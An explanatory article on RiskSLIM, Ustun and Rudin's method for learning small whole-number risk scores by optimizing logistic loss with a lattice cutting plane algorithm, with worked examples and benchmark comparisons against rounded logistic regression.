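# RiskSLIM: Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin's method for learning optimized risk scores

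## What a risk score is and how RiskSLIM defines the best one

A risk score is a short table of whole-number points that a person can add up by hand and convert to a probability. Doctors use risk scores to estimate the chance of a stroke or of death in intensive care, courts the chance of a new arrest, and lenders the chance of a default. RiskSLIM (Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Model) is a method for learning such a table from data by solving a single optimization problem, whereas the usual practice is to fit a regression and then round its coefficients. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin posted the method in 2016 as *Learning Optimized Risk Scores from Large-Scale Datasets*, presented it in 2017 at KDD, a data-mining conference, as *Optimized risk scores*, and published their full account, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2019.

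Ustun and Rudin open with the example of CHADS2, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. A patient gets 1 point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, an age of 75 or over, and diabetes. An earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack (a "mini-stroke") adds 2 points. The total runs from 0 to 6, and the risk of stroke rises with it: 1.9% at a total of 0, 2.8% at 1, 4.0% at 2, 5.9% at 3, 8.5% at 4, 12.5% at 5 and 18.2% at 6.

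So a 78-year-old with hypertension and none of the other conditions has a total of 2 and a yearly stroke risk of 4.0%. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from Japan, gives the score's risk figures as strokes per 100 patient-years without antithrombotic therapy and traces them to 1,733 Medicare patients. The figures are imprecise. *Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of trials and guidelines, gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.5% to 27.4% for a total of 6.

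People chose the points in CHADS2, though its percentages came from data. Ustun and Rudin credit a panel of experts with the points. Brian Gage and colleagues, who introduced the score in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (2001), say they combined two existing schemes and assigned the points. Other builders pick some features, fit a logistic regression, then scale and round the coefficients. With either approach, if the score performs badly, the builder can't tell whether the cause is the shortcuts or the requirement that the table be so small. RiskSLIM is meant to separate these two causes by finding the best table that meets the builder's requirements.

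*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) describes SLIM, an earlier method by Ustun and Rudin. SLIM also produces small tables of whole-number points, but it defines the best table as the one that makes the fewest classification errors. It suits a yes-or-no decision at one fixed cutoff, where it should do better than RiskSLIM. But it doesn't give probabilities, and its totals may not rank patients accurately away from that cutoff. RiskSLIM is for users who want the probability, perhaps because different levels of risk call for different treatments.

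### Reading a RiskSLIM score

Ustun and Rudin trained the following score on 961 mammography cases. It estimates the probability that the patient has breast cancer.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | +1 |
| Age 60 or over | +1 |
| Oval shape | −1 |
| Obscured margin | −1 |
| Circumscribed margin | −2 |

A 66-year-old whose mammogram shows an irregular shape with an obscured margin scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which the table of risks under the score converts to a 73.1% risk of cancer. That is high for a total of one point, but 46.3% of the cases in the data had cancer. The percentages apply to groups with a similar cancer rate and would be badly wrong for women at routine screening.

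The conversion uses the logistic function:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(intercept + total)))

The intercept is a constant that the method learns along with the points. Users never see it, because the printed risks already include it. In the mammography score it is 0, so a total of 1 gives a risk of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731.

The same formula is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk. On that scale it becomes

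log-odds = intercept + total

One point therefore always adds one unit to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The intercept must also be a whole number. If the inputs are whole numbers too (most are yes-or-no items, coded 1 or 0), the log-odds can only be a whole number, so the risk can only take values from one fixed list. The table below shows this for four scores that Ustun and Rudin trained on unrelated problems. Each row starts with a risk and gives the corresponding total for each outcome.

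| Predicted risk | Log-odds | Breast cancer | Rearrest after prison | Client opens a bank account | Seizure in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | −3 | −3 | | −1 | 0 |
| 11.9% | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 26.9% | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 88.1% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 95.3% | 3 | | 4 | | 6 |

The data determine which cases get which predicted risk, and the intercept shifts the total scores up or down, but neither changes the set of possible risks. A score of this kind cannot assign a risk of 35%, because it has no possible value between 26.9% and 50.0%.

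CHADS2 does not have this restriction, because its risks were calculated separately from patient data. Its stroke rate rises by a factor of about 1.5 per point, which is roughly 0.4 of a unit of log-odds. RiskSLIM could not reproduce that table with the same points, because it has to give an item whose effect is 0.4 either 0 or 1. This is a limitation for outcomes with many weak predictors, and some later methods relax it by dividing the total by a multiplier before converting it to a risk. Inputs that are not whole numbers can also produce risks outside the fixed list. For instance, Ustun and Rudin's spam filter multiplies its points by word frequencies, so its totals are fractions.

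### What makes one score better than another

Ustun and Rudin mainly want a score to be calibrated, meaning that the predicted risk matches the share of cases in which the outcome occurred. If a score is calibrated, about 27 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 26.9% have the disease.

Ustun and Rudin summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, or CAL, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk over all cases. A lower CAL means better calibration. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 26.9% and 30 of them are ill, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 73.1% and 66 of them are ill. The gaps are 3.1 and 7.1 percentage points, so CAL is 5.1%.

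CAL has a loophole. In a dataset of telemarketing calls, 11.3% of clients opened an account, and one of the rounding methods that Ustun and Rudin tested produced a score that gave every client the same risk of 11.9%. Its CAL on the training data was under 1%, and it was useless. They therefore report a measure of ranking as well. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. With two ill patients at totals of 2 and 0 and two healthy ones at 1 and −1, the ill patient has the higher total in three of the four possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The telemarketing score got exactly 0.5. (Ties count as half a win. Ustun and Rudin's printed formula leaves this out, but their figure of 0.5 for a constant score requires it.)

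Both measures make a score look better than it is if the builder computes them on the same cases used to build it. Five-fold cross-validation avoids this. The builder splits the data into five parts, trains a score on four, tests it on the fifth, repeats this until each part has served once as the test, and averages the results. With the 961 mammography cases, each round trains on about 769 and tests on about 192. The builder then trains a sixth score on all the data for actual use. The cross-validated figures strictly describe the other five scores, which may have different items or points from the sixth.

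### The optimization problem

RiskSLIM optimizes neither CAL nor AUC directly. It chooses the points that

minimize (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C0 × (model size), with all points and the intercept in L

Here n is the number of cases in the training data, and the sum runs over all of them. For case i, yᵢ is +1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not, and sᵢ is the intercept plus that case's total points. Model size is the number of features with non-zero points, not counting the intercept. The builder chooses C0, a positive number that sets the penalty for each feature, and L, the set of whole-number combinations that the method may consider.

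The first term is the logistic loss. For a single case, it equals minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual outcome. A patient with a predicted risk of 73.1% adds 0.31 to the sum if ill and 1.31 if healthy. At a predicted risk of 95.3%, these values become 0.05 and 3.05, so the loss is larger when a wrong prediction is more confident. SLIM instead counts one error for a healthy patient whether the predicted risk was 51% or 99%.

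This is also the reason for choosing the loss. Imagine a group in which 30% of patients are ill, with the same predicted risk for everyone. The average loss is 0.693 if that prediction is 50%, and it falls to its minimum of 0.611 at a prediction of exactly 30%. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if, as here, only the true probability minimizes its average. In theory, calibration is guaranteed only if the true risk follows a logistic curve in the features, which few real risks do exactly. Ustun and Rudin also cite a theoretical link between a reweighted version of the loss and AUC. Beyond that, they rely on experiments, which show that scores with a lower loss usually have better CAL and AUC. The example also shows that limiting predictions to a fixed list of risks can increase the loss very little. The nearest available value to 30% is 26.9%, where the loss is 0.613.

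C0 is how much extra loss the builder will accept to use one fewer feature. If C0 is 0.01, a sixth feature is worth including if it lowers the loss from 0.476 to 0.460, but not if it lowers it only to 0.470. A model with no points has a loss of 0.693, so if C0 is higher than that, no feature can reduce the loss enough to be included, and the best table is empty.

### What the builder chooses

Few builders can judge whether 0.01 is the right value for the penalty C0. They are more likely to know that a nurse will tolerate five items, and Ustun and Rudin recommend stating that directly as a limit on model size and setting C0 to a tiny value such as 0.00000001. The limit then controls the model's size, and C0 only breaks ties, so that the method returns the shorter of two tables with equal loss. Ustun and Rudin prove that there is always a C0 small enough to have this effect. Nobody can compute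 the threshold in advance, so they use the smallest value that their software handles reliably.

Someone building a score without a fixed size limit can solve the problem once for each number of features, starting at one, and compare the cross-validated results. This is simpler than trying a range of values for the penalty C0, because there is no way to know beforehand which values will produce which sizes.

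Ustun and Rudin's benchmarks limit the points for each feature to between −5 and 5, and the intercept to between −100 and 100. Five points multiply the odds by about 148, so a wider range would rarely help, although their score for poisonous mushrooms does give 5 points to a foul odor. A wider range also wouldn't make the scale finer, because the smallest possible effect would still be one whole point.

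The builder can also add rules about what the table may contain. For a seizure score built with Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin imposed sign constraints so that a history of seizures could not lower the predicted risk. They also barred redundant pairs, such as "male" and "female", and allowed at most two cutoffs for the frequency of any one brain-wave pattern so that clinicians would not have to check several. Rules like these are easy to write down once each feature has an on/off variable that equals 1 when its points are non-zero. For example, the builder can keep "male" and "female" from both appearing by requiring their two variables to sum to at most 1.

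A rule can also concern the predictions. The builder might require a predicted risk of at least 90% for men with hypertension. Since 90% corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2, this rule sets a lower limit on a sum of points. Ustun and Rudin's posted manuscript also lists a fairness limit, which the journal version omits. It is meant to keep the rate at which the score flags members of one group to at least 80% of the rate for another. The manuscript gives the condition as a ratio of at most 0.8, which would require a disparity; the ratio should be at least 0.8. The limit also requires a cutoff for flagging someone, which an ordinary risk score leaves to the user.

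Every added rule removes candidates from L, so the lowest achievable loss can only stay the same or rise. Many candidates remain, though. One benchmark dataset, used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has 36 features. A table with exactly five of them can use any of 376,992 combinations, and each feature can have any of ten non-zero point values from −5 to 5, which gives 37.7 billion tables. Including tables with fewer features raises the total to about 38.3 billion. Each table can have any of 201 intercepts, so there are 7.7 trillion candidates. Computing the loss of one candidate from scratch requires going through the records of 32,561 people.

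## How the algorithm finds the best score and certifies it

RiskSLIM's solver can avoid computing the loss of all 7.7 trillion candidates because each loss it computes also limits how low the others can be. It gets these limits from cuts, which are linear functions that each touch the loss at one point and never rise above it. The logistic loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so its tangent at any point is a cut.

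### Cuts in a problem with one coefficient

Suppose that the outcome occurred in 80% of the training cases, and that the score has no features, only an intercept λ that can be any whole number from −5 to 5. Its loss is

0.8 log(1 + exp(−λ)) + 0.2 log(1 + exp(λ))

The slope of this loss at any λ is the predicted risk minus 0.8. At λ = 0 the predicted risk is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693, so the slope is −0.3 and the cut is 0.693 − 0.3λ.

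The ordinary cutting plane method, which dates from 1960, adds one cut per round. It estimates each candidate's loss by the highest cut there and finds the candidate with the lowest estimate. It then computes the true loss at that candidate to make the next cut. The lowest estimate is a lower bound on the best possible loss, because no candidate's loss is below its cuts. The smallest true loss found so far is an upper bound. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds, divided by the upper bound.

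| Cut added at λ = | True loss there | Upper bound | Lower bound | Cuts now lowest at λ = | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.007 | 0.693 | 0.393 | 1 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.444 | 2 | 13.4% |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 1 | 0% |

(The first cut alone falls to −0.807 at λ = 5, but a loss cannot be negative, so the lower bound starts at 0.)

After the fourth cut, the lower bound equals the true loss at λ = 1, so no other candidate can have a lower loss. The method proves this after computing only four of the eleven losses. For example, it never computes the loss at λ = 3, because the cut from λ = 5 shows that this loss is at least 0.620.

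With more coefficients, a cut has one slope for each of them, and computing it still takes one pass through the data.

### Why the ordinary method stalls

Finding the lowest point of the cuts is trivial with eleven candidates. With 20 features, it means solving an integer program, an optimization problem over whole numbers, and the ordinary method has to solve a new one in every round. The early programs are easy because a few cuts describe the loss only crudely. Each added cut makes the next program harder, and the solving time eventually grows exponentially. The method stalls at the first round it can't finish in the time available.

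It can't use an approximate answer either. Suppose that in the example above, with cuts at 0 and 5, the method stopped at λ = 3 without finding that the cuts are lower at λ = 1. It would take 0.620 as its lower bound, compute a true loss of 0.649, and report a gap of only 4.4%. But the best loss is 0.513, well below the supposed lower bound. In their preprint, Ustun and Rudin also consider methods that place each cut at a central point of the problem and need no lower bound. These would stall too, because finding a central point among whole-number solutions is another hard problem.

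### The lattice cutting plane algorithm

Ustun and Rudin avoid this with the lattice cutting plane algorithm (LCPA), which adds its cuts during a single branch-and-bound search. Branch and bound splits the set of possible solutions into regions and discards those that provably cannot hold the best one. Within a region, LCPA temporarily allows fractional points. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve than an integer program. The search starts with one region that covers everything, and then repeats these steps:

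1. Take a region from the list and find the lowest point of the cuts in it, allowing fractions. The value there is a lower bound for every table in the region.
2. Discard the region if it contains no permitted solution, or if its lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound.
3. If a coefficient in the solution is fractional, split the region there. For a value of 1.32, one part requires at most 1 and the other at least 2.
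4. If all coefficients are whole, compute the true loss and add a cut. If the solution is the best so far, its true objective value (the loss plus the penalty for features) becomes the new upper bound. Then solve the region again with the new cut.
5. Set the overall lower bound to the smallest bound among the remaining regions, and stop if the gap is small enough.

Suppose LCPA starts the one-coefficient example with cuts at 0 and 5. The cuts are lowest at λ = 1.32, so LCPA splits the range into λ ≤ 1 and λ ≥ 2. In the first region, the lowest point is at a whole number, λ = 1, so LCPA computes the true loss there, 0.513, makes it the upper bound and adds a cut. The new cut shows that no point in this region has a loss below 0.513, so LCPA closes the region. In the second region, the cuts are lowest at λ = 2.07, with a value of 0.440, so LCPA splits again. One part contains only λ = 2, which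 has a true loss of 0.527. The other starts at λ = 3, where the cuts are already at 0.620. Both values are above 0.513, so the search ends.

Ustun and Rudin's pseudocode, in both the journal and the preprint, sets the upper bound incorrectly. It uses the value of the cuts at the new solution, which in this example would be 0.393, a loss that no candidate achieves. Their text gives the correct rule, which is to use the true objective value of the best whole-number solution. The pseudocode also omits the step of solving the region again after adding a cut, which optimization software does automatically.

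LCPA can add a cut without first solving an integer program to proven optimality. It also keeps valid upper and lower bounds on the optimal value throughout the search, and these bounds can only tighten. Someone who stops early therefore still has a score and a correct limit on how far it could be from the best one.

### How the running time grows

Ustun and Rudin compared the two methods on artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, and allowed points from −10 to 10. To make the problem hard, they built the data from 683 real breast cancer records by copying the nine original features and adding noise, so many of the features were near-duplicates. The ordinary method stalled in round 86, and after six hours it had a poor score and a large gap.

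LCPA had a score with a loss within 10% of the optimum after 9 minutes and 4,655 cuts. It found the optimal score after 234 minutes and 11,665 cuts, a figure that Ustun and Rudin give only in the preprint. It spent the remaining time narrowing the gap because it had not yet proved that this score was optimal.

Ustun and Rudin also tried Knitro, a commercial solver that can handle the original problem without cuts. It worked only when there were few cases or few features, because it spent too much time on passes through the data.

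LCPA uses the data only to compute a true loss or a cut. For a fixed number of features, this work grows in proportion to the number of cases. When Ustun and Rudin ran the ordinary method on 10 features and increased the number of cases from 1,000 to 10 million, the time spent solving integer programs stayed roughly constant and only the time spent computing cuts grew. On their six real datasets, LCPA spent less than 1% of its running time computing cuts, so adding many more cases would have added little to the total.

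Large numbers of features are harder to handle. If points run from −5 to 5, each extra feature multiplies the number of candidates by 11, and in the worst case LCPA has to add a cut at every candidate. Limiting the model size slows this growth, but going from 36 features to 72 still multiplies the number of possible five-feature combinations by 37.

### Finding good scores sooner

The results on the artificial data come from a basic version of LCPA. Ustun and Rudin then added several procedures that improve either the upper or the lower bound.

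*Sequential rounding* turns a fractional solution into a whole-number one. It tries rounding each coefficient up and down, keeps the single change that gives the lowest objective value, and repeats this for the remaining coefficients. With 36 features and an intercept, there are 137 billion ways to round, and this procedure makes about 1,400 evaluations.

*Polishing* starts from a whole-number solution. It tries every permitted value for each coefficient in turn, makes the single best change, and repeats until no single change helps. The result can still fall short of the optimum because some improvements require changing two coefficients at once, such as replacing one feature with a better one when the table already has the maximum of five.

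In a test with 30 features, LCPA with both procedures found a better upper bound than the basic version. But Ustun and Rudin note in the preprint that polishing alone did even better.

*Bound tightening* uses the search's results so far to exclude more solutions. Suppose C0, the penalty per feature, is 0.01, the best objective value so far is 0.50, and the loss cannot be below 0.44. Then the optimal table has at most six features, because a seventh would bring the total to at least 0.51. With the tiny C0 that Ustun and Rudin recommend, this rule excludes nothing until the gap is almost closed. The procedure also tightens the limits on the loss.

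In the *warm start*, before the main search, LCPA runs the ordinary cutting plane method with fractional points allowed. That version is easy to solve, so it doesn't stall. LCPA keeps the cuts, then rounds and polishes the fractional solutions to get a good first score. Without this step, its first scores may be poor because it has few cuts to guide the search.

### How often it reached a proof

Ustun and Rudin ran the improved solver on six real datasets, allowing at most five features and 20 minutes of running time. The lower bounds in this table are calculated from their rounded losses and gaps.

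| Outcome to predict | Cases | Features available | Loss of the score found | Proven lower bound | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 961 | 14 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 8,124 | 113 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.0% |
| Client opens a bank account | 41,188 | 57 | 0.289 | 0.279 | 3.5% |
| Rearrest after prison | 22,530 | 48 | 0.609 | 0.585 | 3.9% |
| Income over $50,000 | 32,561 | 36 | 0.385 | 0.348 | 9.7% |
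| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | 0.349 | 0.252 | 27.8% |

The solver certified the optimum on two of the six datasets. Ustun and Rudin describe the other optimality gaps as small, which is fair for those of 3.5% and 3.9% but hard to accept for the spam dataset.

A gap can mean that a better score exists, or only that the solver has not yet ruled one out. For income, one of Ustun and Rudin's rounding methods found a better score, a five-feature table with a loss of 0.383 compared with RiskSLIM's 0.385. For spam, none of the other methods they tried came close to RiskSLIM's loss, so the weak lower bound may account for much of the gap, but these results don't show whether it does.

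The number of features doesn't explain the pattern, since the mushroom data have the most. A few features, such as odor, separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones almost perfectly, and Ustun and Rudin say that a proof is easy in such cases because many solutions are good and the lower bound is soon close to the optimum. They name two things that slow the proof:

- **Correlated features.** If two features carry nearly the same information, exchanging one for the other barely changes the loss. The search then has to examine many regions that contain almost equally good tables.
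- **Real-valued features.** The spam data consist of word and character frequencies, which make the problem harder than yes-or-no items do.

If the gap is wide, the person building the score could therefore remove near-duplicate features, replace measurements with a few yes-or-no cutoffs, or let the algorithm run longer. The first two options change the features, so the certificate would then apply only to tables built from the new ones.

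### What a certificate proves

A gap of zero proves that no permitted table has a lower objective value on the training data. With a tiny C0 and a limit on model size, this means that no permitted table has a lower logistic loss. A zero gap doesn't prove that the score has the best calibration or AUC, even on the training data, because the solver optimizes neither. It also doesn't prove that the score will work on new patients. Testing that requires cross-validation and, better, data from another hospital. Other tables with different features may be as good or almost as good.

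The certificate is most useful when a score performs poorly, because it rules out rounding as the cause. Ustun and Rudin conclude that if a certified score performs badly on the training data, and about equally badly in cross-validation, the constraints are too strict and the builder should relax them. The features may instead be weak predictors of the outcome. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression to all the features helps distinguish between these explanations. If the regression performs no better than the certified score, relaxing the limits on size and points is unlikely to help much.

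Ustun and Rudin's seizure score shows what can go wrong without a certificate. The hospital's doctors wanted at most four features and imposed 20 further constraints. The best score made by rounding that met these requirements had a cross-validated AUC of 0.745, and someone with only that result might have blamed the requirements for its performance. RiskSLIM chose from 87 features and found a score that met the same requirements with an AUC of 0.801. It proved this score optimal on the training data within 20 minutes.

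### The risk-slim software

Ustun distributes the solver as a Python package, *risk-slim*. Its BSD 3-Clause license lets anyone use and modify the code, but the package depends on CPLEX, IBM's optimization software. CPLEX is free for students and faculty at accredited institutions, though a hospital or company may have to pay for it.

The package shows little sign of maintenance. As of May 2026 it had no official release, and users had to install it from the source code. The front page still carried Ustun's note that development would resume in fall 2020. Planned work includes documentation, calibration plots and support for an open-source solver.

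The user supplies a file with the outcome and features of each case, and sets the largest number of points, the largest intercept, the maximum model size, C0 and a time limit. The data need preparation before this. For their benchmarks, Ustun and Rudin dropped cases with missing values and converted categories and some measurements into yes-or-no items. The introductory example in *risk slim*, a text copy of the package's files, limits the main search to 30 seconds. That may be far too short for a harder dataset, so users should check the gap before calling a score optimal. The search must run on a single processor core, so extra cores won't speed it up.

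Users can limit the size and sign of a feature's points through ordinary settings. For any other rule, such as allowing cell size or cell shape but not both, they have to write a CPLEX constraint in code. The package's example of such a rule turns off rounding, polishing, bound tightening and the warm start, with a comment that users turn them on at their own risk. Ustun and Rudin give part of the reason in the preprint, where they explain that rounding and polishing respect limits on size and sign but may produce tables that break other rules. Users who need such rules may therefore lose much of what makes the solver fast.

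The formula for the slopes of the cuts in Ustun and Rudin's journal article has the wrong sign inside the exponential. The package's code has the correct sign, so anyone writing their own version should take the formula from there.

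## How its scores compare with rounded logistic regression

A certificate covers only the training data. Ustun and Rudin also tested whether RiskSLIM's scores predict new cases better than rounded logistic regression, using six public datasets and the hospital seizure data. RiskSLIM did much better than the usual ways of rounding, mainly on calibration. On the public datasets, it did only a little better than their own stronger versions of rounding.

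### Three ways to round a regression

Suppose a regression has an intercept of 0 and gives three yes-or-no items the coefficients 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. A patient with only the first item has log-odds of 0.4, which is a risk of 60%. Builders commonly turn such coefficients into points in one of three ways.

*Plain rounding* replaces each coefficient with the nearest whole number. In this example, all three coefficients round to 0, so the table is empty and everyone gets a risk of 50%.

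*Rescaled rounding* multiplies every coefficient by the same number before rounding, to keep small ones from rounding to zero. To make the largest coefficient 5, the builder multiplies by 12.5 and gets points of 5, 4 and −3 (the last is −2.5 before rounding). This step is common in medical scores. The multiplier was 10 for SAPS II, a score for intensive care patients, and 8 for EDACS, a score for chest pain.

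*Unit weighting* gives each item +1 or −1 according to the sign of its coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.2 gets the same weight as a coefficient of 2. The method goes back to a parole score that Ernest Burgess published in 1928, and it is still common in criminal justice.

| Conversion | Points | Risk with only the first item | Risk with only the third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fitted regression) | 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | 60% | 45% |
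| Plain rounding | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Rescaled rounding | 5, 4, −3 | 99% | 5% |
| Unit weighting | 1, 1, −1 | 73% | 27% |
| Rescaled rounding, total divided by 12.5 | 5, 4, −3 | 60% | 44% |

Rescaling puts the patients in nearly the right order, but it predicts near-certainty where the risk is mild. Dividing the total by 12.5 before converting it to a probability corrects this. Such a divisor is called a multiplier. RiskSLIM doesn't have one, but the later method in *FasterRisk* (2022) returns one with every score.

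### Results on six datasets

To build the baselines, Ustun and Rudin fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to each dataset, each with a different penalty on large coefficients. Some of these penalties, such as the lasso, set many coefficients to exactly zero, leaving a model with few features. For each of the usual conversions, they took the regression with the best cross-validated AUC among those with at most five features and rounded it.

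They also proposed pooled methods, which round all 1,100 regressions and keep the best score that meets the size limit. The pooled method in the table below also applies the polishing step from RiskSLIM's solver to each score. Every method could use at most five features, with points from −5 to 5. Each cell gives CAL (lower is better), then AUC (higher is better), averaged over the test parts of five-fold cross-validation.

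| Outcome to predict | RiskSLIM | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weighting | Pooled rounding with polishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 2.6%, 0.854 | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 25.4%, 0.814 | 3.1%, 0.854 |
| Breast cancer | 5.0%, 0.843 | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 8.5%, 0.842 | 7.1%, 0.841 |
| Poisonous mushroom | 1.8%, 0.989 | 22.1%, 0.890 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 19.9%, 0.969 | 4.6%, 0.986 |
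| Rearrest after prison | 2.4%, 0.699 | 7.3%, 0.555 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 21.8%, 0.698 | 1.4%, 0.676 |
| Spam | 11.7%, 0.928 | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 33.4%, 0.861 | 16.3%, 0.913 |
| Client opens a bank account | 1.3%, 0.760 | 2.6%, 0.574 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 6.2%, 0.715 | 1.3%, 0.760 |

Counting ties, RiskSLIM had the best CAL on five of the six datasets and the best AUC on five. No other method beat it on both measures for any dataset.

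Plain rounding ranked cases badly because it dropped features. It could use up to five, but its final scores kept three for breast cancer, two for income, one each for mushrooms, rearrest and spam, and none for the bank account.

Rescaled rounding and unit weighting often ranked cases about as well as RiskSLIM. On rearrest, unit weighting had an AUC of 0.698 and RiskSLIM 0.699. On breast cancer, rescaled rounding was ahead by 0.003, a difference that chance could easily produce with 961 cases.

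Their probabilities were much worse. Rescaled rounding did worse than a constant prediction on five of the six datasets. On the income data its loss was 0.777, while giving everyone the average risk of 24.1% would have a loss of 0.552. On the bank account data rescaled rounding had a loss of 11.9 and a CAL of about 11%, as expected from a score that gives almost every client a risk near zero when 11.3% of them open an account. Ustun and Rudin suggest that builders overlook this problem because it has far less effect on AUC.

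### How much pooling closes the gap

Pooling fixes the worst failures of plain rounding, because rounding is very unlikely to turn every coefficient to zero in all 1,100 regressions. On the income dataset, pooling without polishing cut calibration error (CAL) from 10.5% to 3.0% and raised AUC from 0.787 to 0.845.

Polishing helped most where the pooled scores were still badly calibrated. It cut CAL from 12.6% to 4.6% on mushrooms and from 26.5% to 16.3% on spam. Ustun and Rudin explain that polishing can only reduce the loss, though this guarantee applies only to the training data. On test data, polishing sometimes made results slightly worse. On breast cancer, for example, AUC fell from 0.845 to 0.841.

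With polishing, the pooled method tied with RiskSLIM on the bank account data and matched its AUC on income. On rearrest, the pooled method had a better CAL but a worse AUC. RiskSLIM's clearest lead was on spam. So on these datasets, a builder could get most of the improvement over the usual conversions by rounding many regressions and tracking the loss, while exact optimization added less.

Pooling requires fitting many more models than RiskSLIM, however. The builder picks one of 1,100 scores by its cross-validated AUC, so that AUC is too optimistic an estimate for new cases. Correcting this bias requires a second cross-validation inside each round of the first, which takes 33,000 regressions in total, compared with six runs for RiskSLIM.

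### Does a lower loss mean better calibration?

Ustun and Rudin attribute RiskSLIM's good calibration to its low loss. This explanation holds for the large differences in the table but not for all the small ones. On the full rearrest data, RiskSLIM's final score had a lower loss than the polished pooled score (0.609 against 0.618) but a worse CAL (2.6% against 1.1%). On the income data, its final score had a lower loss than the pooled score without polishing but again a worse CAL (4.2% against 2.6%).

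This can happen because the logistic loss depends on both calibration and how well a score separates cases. A score that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is high. Better separation can therefore lower the loss even if calibration gets slightly worse.

Whole-number points can also leave the average predicted risk too high or too low. In an ordinary logistic regression with no penalty, the average predicted risk always equals the average observed risk on the training data. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to the intercept is the difference between these two averages, and the regression can adjust the intercept until the slope is zero. RiskSLIM can only move the intercept in whole steps. In the earlier example with one coefficient, the outcome occurred in 80% of cases, but the certified best intercept of 1 gave a predicted risk of 73.1%,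 so the optimal score had a CAL of 6.9%.

The theoretical guarantee of calibration depends on the true risk following a logistic curve, and RiskSLIM's score for the spam data seems to fall far short of it. Its CAL was 11.7% on the test data and 12.3% on the training data, so overfitting isn't the explanation. Two of the five items had points at the limits of 5 and −5. These points multiply frequencies that are often small fractions, so a wider range might have helped. The solver also left a wide optimality gap, so it may have missed a better score.

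On small datasets, part of any CAL is due to chance. If the 192 or so cases in each test part of the breast cancer data were spread evenly over the score's six possible totals, even a perfectly calibrated score would have a CAL of about 5%, because the share of patients with cancer at each total varies by chance. RiskSLIM's 5.0% is therefore about as good as anyone could expect. Chance can't fully explain the spam result, because with about 920 test emails in ten groups, it would account for a CAL of at most about 4%.

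CAL is an average, so it can also hide problems that a user would notice. Ustun and Rudin plotted predicted against observed risk for every score. For some of the rounded scores, the observed risk fell as the predicted risk rose. Plain rounding on the income data gave only risks between about 20% and 60%, so the score could not identify anyone as very likely or very unlikely to have a high income.

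### Repairing a rounded score

A builder who has a rounded score with bad probabilities can keep the points and refit only the conversion. Platt scaling, a standard way of doing this, replaces the usual formula with

log-odds = a + b × total

and estimates a and b from data. In the example with three items, b should come out near 0.08, which is the same as dividing the total by 12.5. The user still adds up the same whole-number points, and only the percentages printed under the table change.

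Ustun and Rudin tried Platt scaling on the plain and rescaled rounding scores for income and rearrest. In their plots, it improved calibration by centering the predicted risks and spreading them out. It didn't improve AUC, because scaling keeps people in the same order as long as the slope b is positive. It also doesn't add distinct totals to a score that has too few, or correct cases where observed risk drops from one total to the next higher one.

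They show the results of Platt scaling only as plots, without the new CAL figures, and the table above compares RiskSLIM with scores that were not Platt scaled. This matters most for rescaled rounding, because Platt scaling is best at correcting its main fault. On the breast cancer and rearrest datasets, where its AUC was already close to RiskSLIM's, Platt scaling might have brought its CAL close as well.

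Builders also don't always apply the logistic formula directly to the points, and they didn't for CHADS2. The high CAL figures for rescaled rounding and unit weighting show that doing so can give poorly calibrated risks, but they probably overstate how badly calibrated published scores are.

### The seizure score with real constraints

RiskSLIM had a larger advantage when the score table had to satisfy many rules, as it did for the seizure data. These rules, described earlier, include the limit of four inputs. The data consist of 5,427 brain-wave recordings from 41 hospitals. The outcome was a seizure in the next 24 hours, which occurred in 12.5% of cases.

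| Method | Obeys all the rules? | Features in final model | Test CAL | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | Yes | 4 | 2.5% | 0.801 |
| Best pooled method | Yes | 3 | 2.8% | 0.745 |
| Plain rounding | No | 2 | 7.0% | 0.743 |
| Rescaled rounding | No | 4 | 12.4% | 0.761 |
| Unit weighting | No | 4 | 24.6% | 0.759 |
| Regression limited to four features, not rounded | No | 4 | 4.4% | 0.742 |
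| Regression with no limits | No | 29 | 2.6% | 0.844 |

The difference in CAL between RiskSLIM and the best pooled method is too small to mean much, since the results from the five test parts overlap almost completely. The AUC results also overlap, ranging from 0.758 to 0.841 for RiskSLIM and from 0.713 to 0.805 for the pooled method, but the gap between the averages is much larger.

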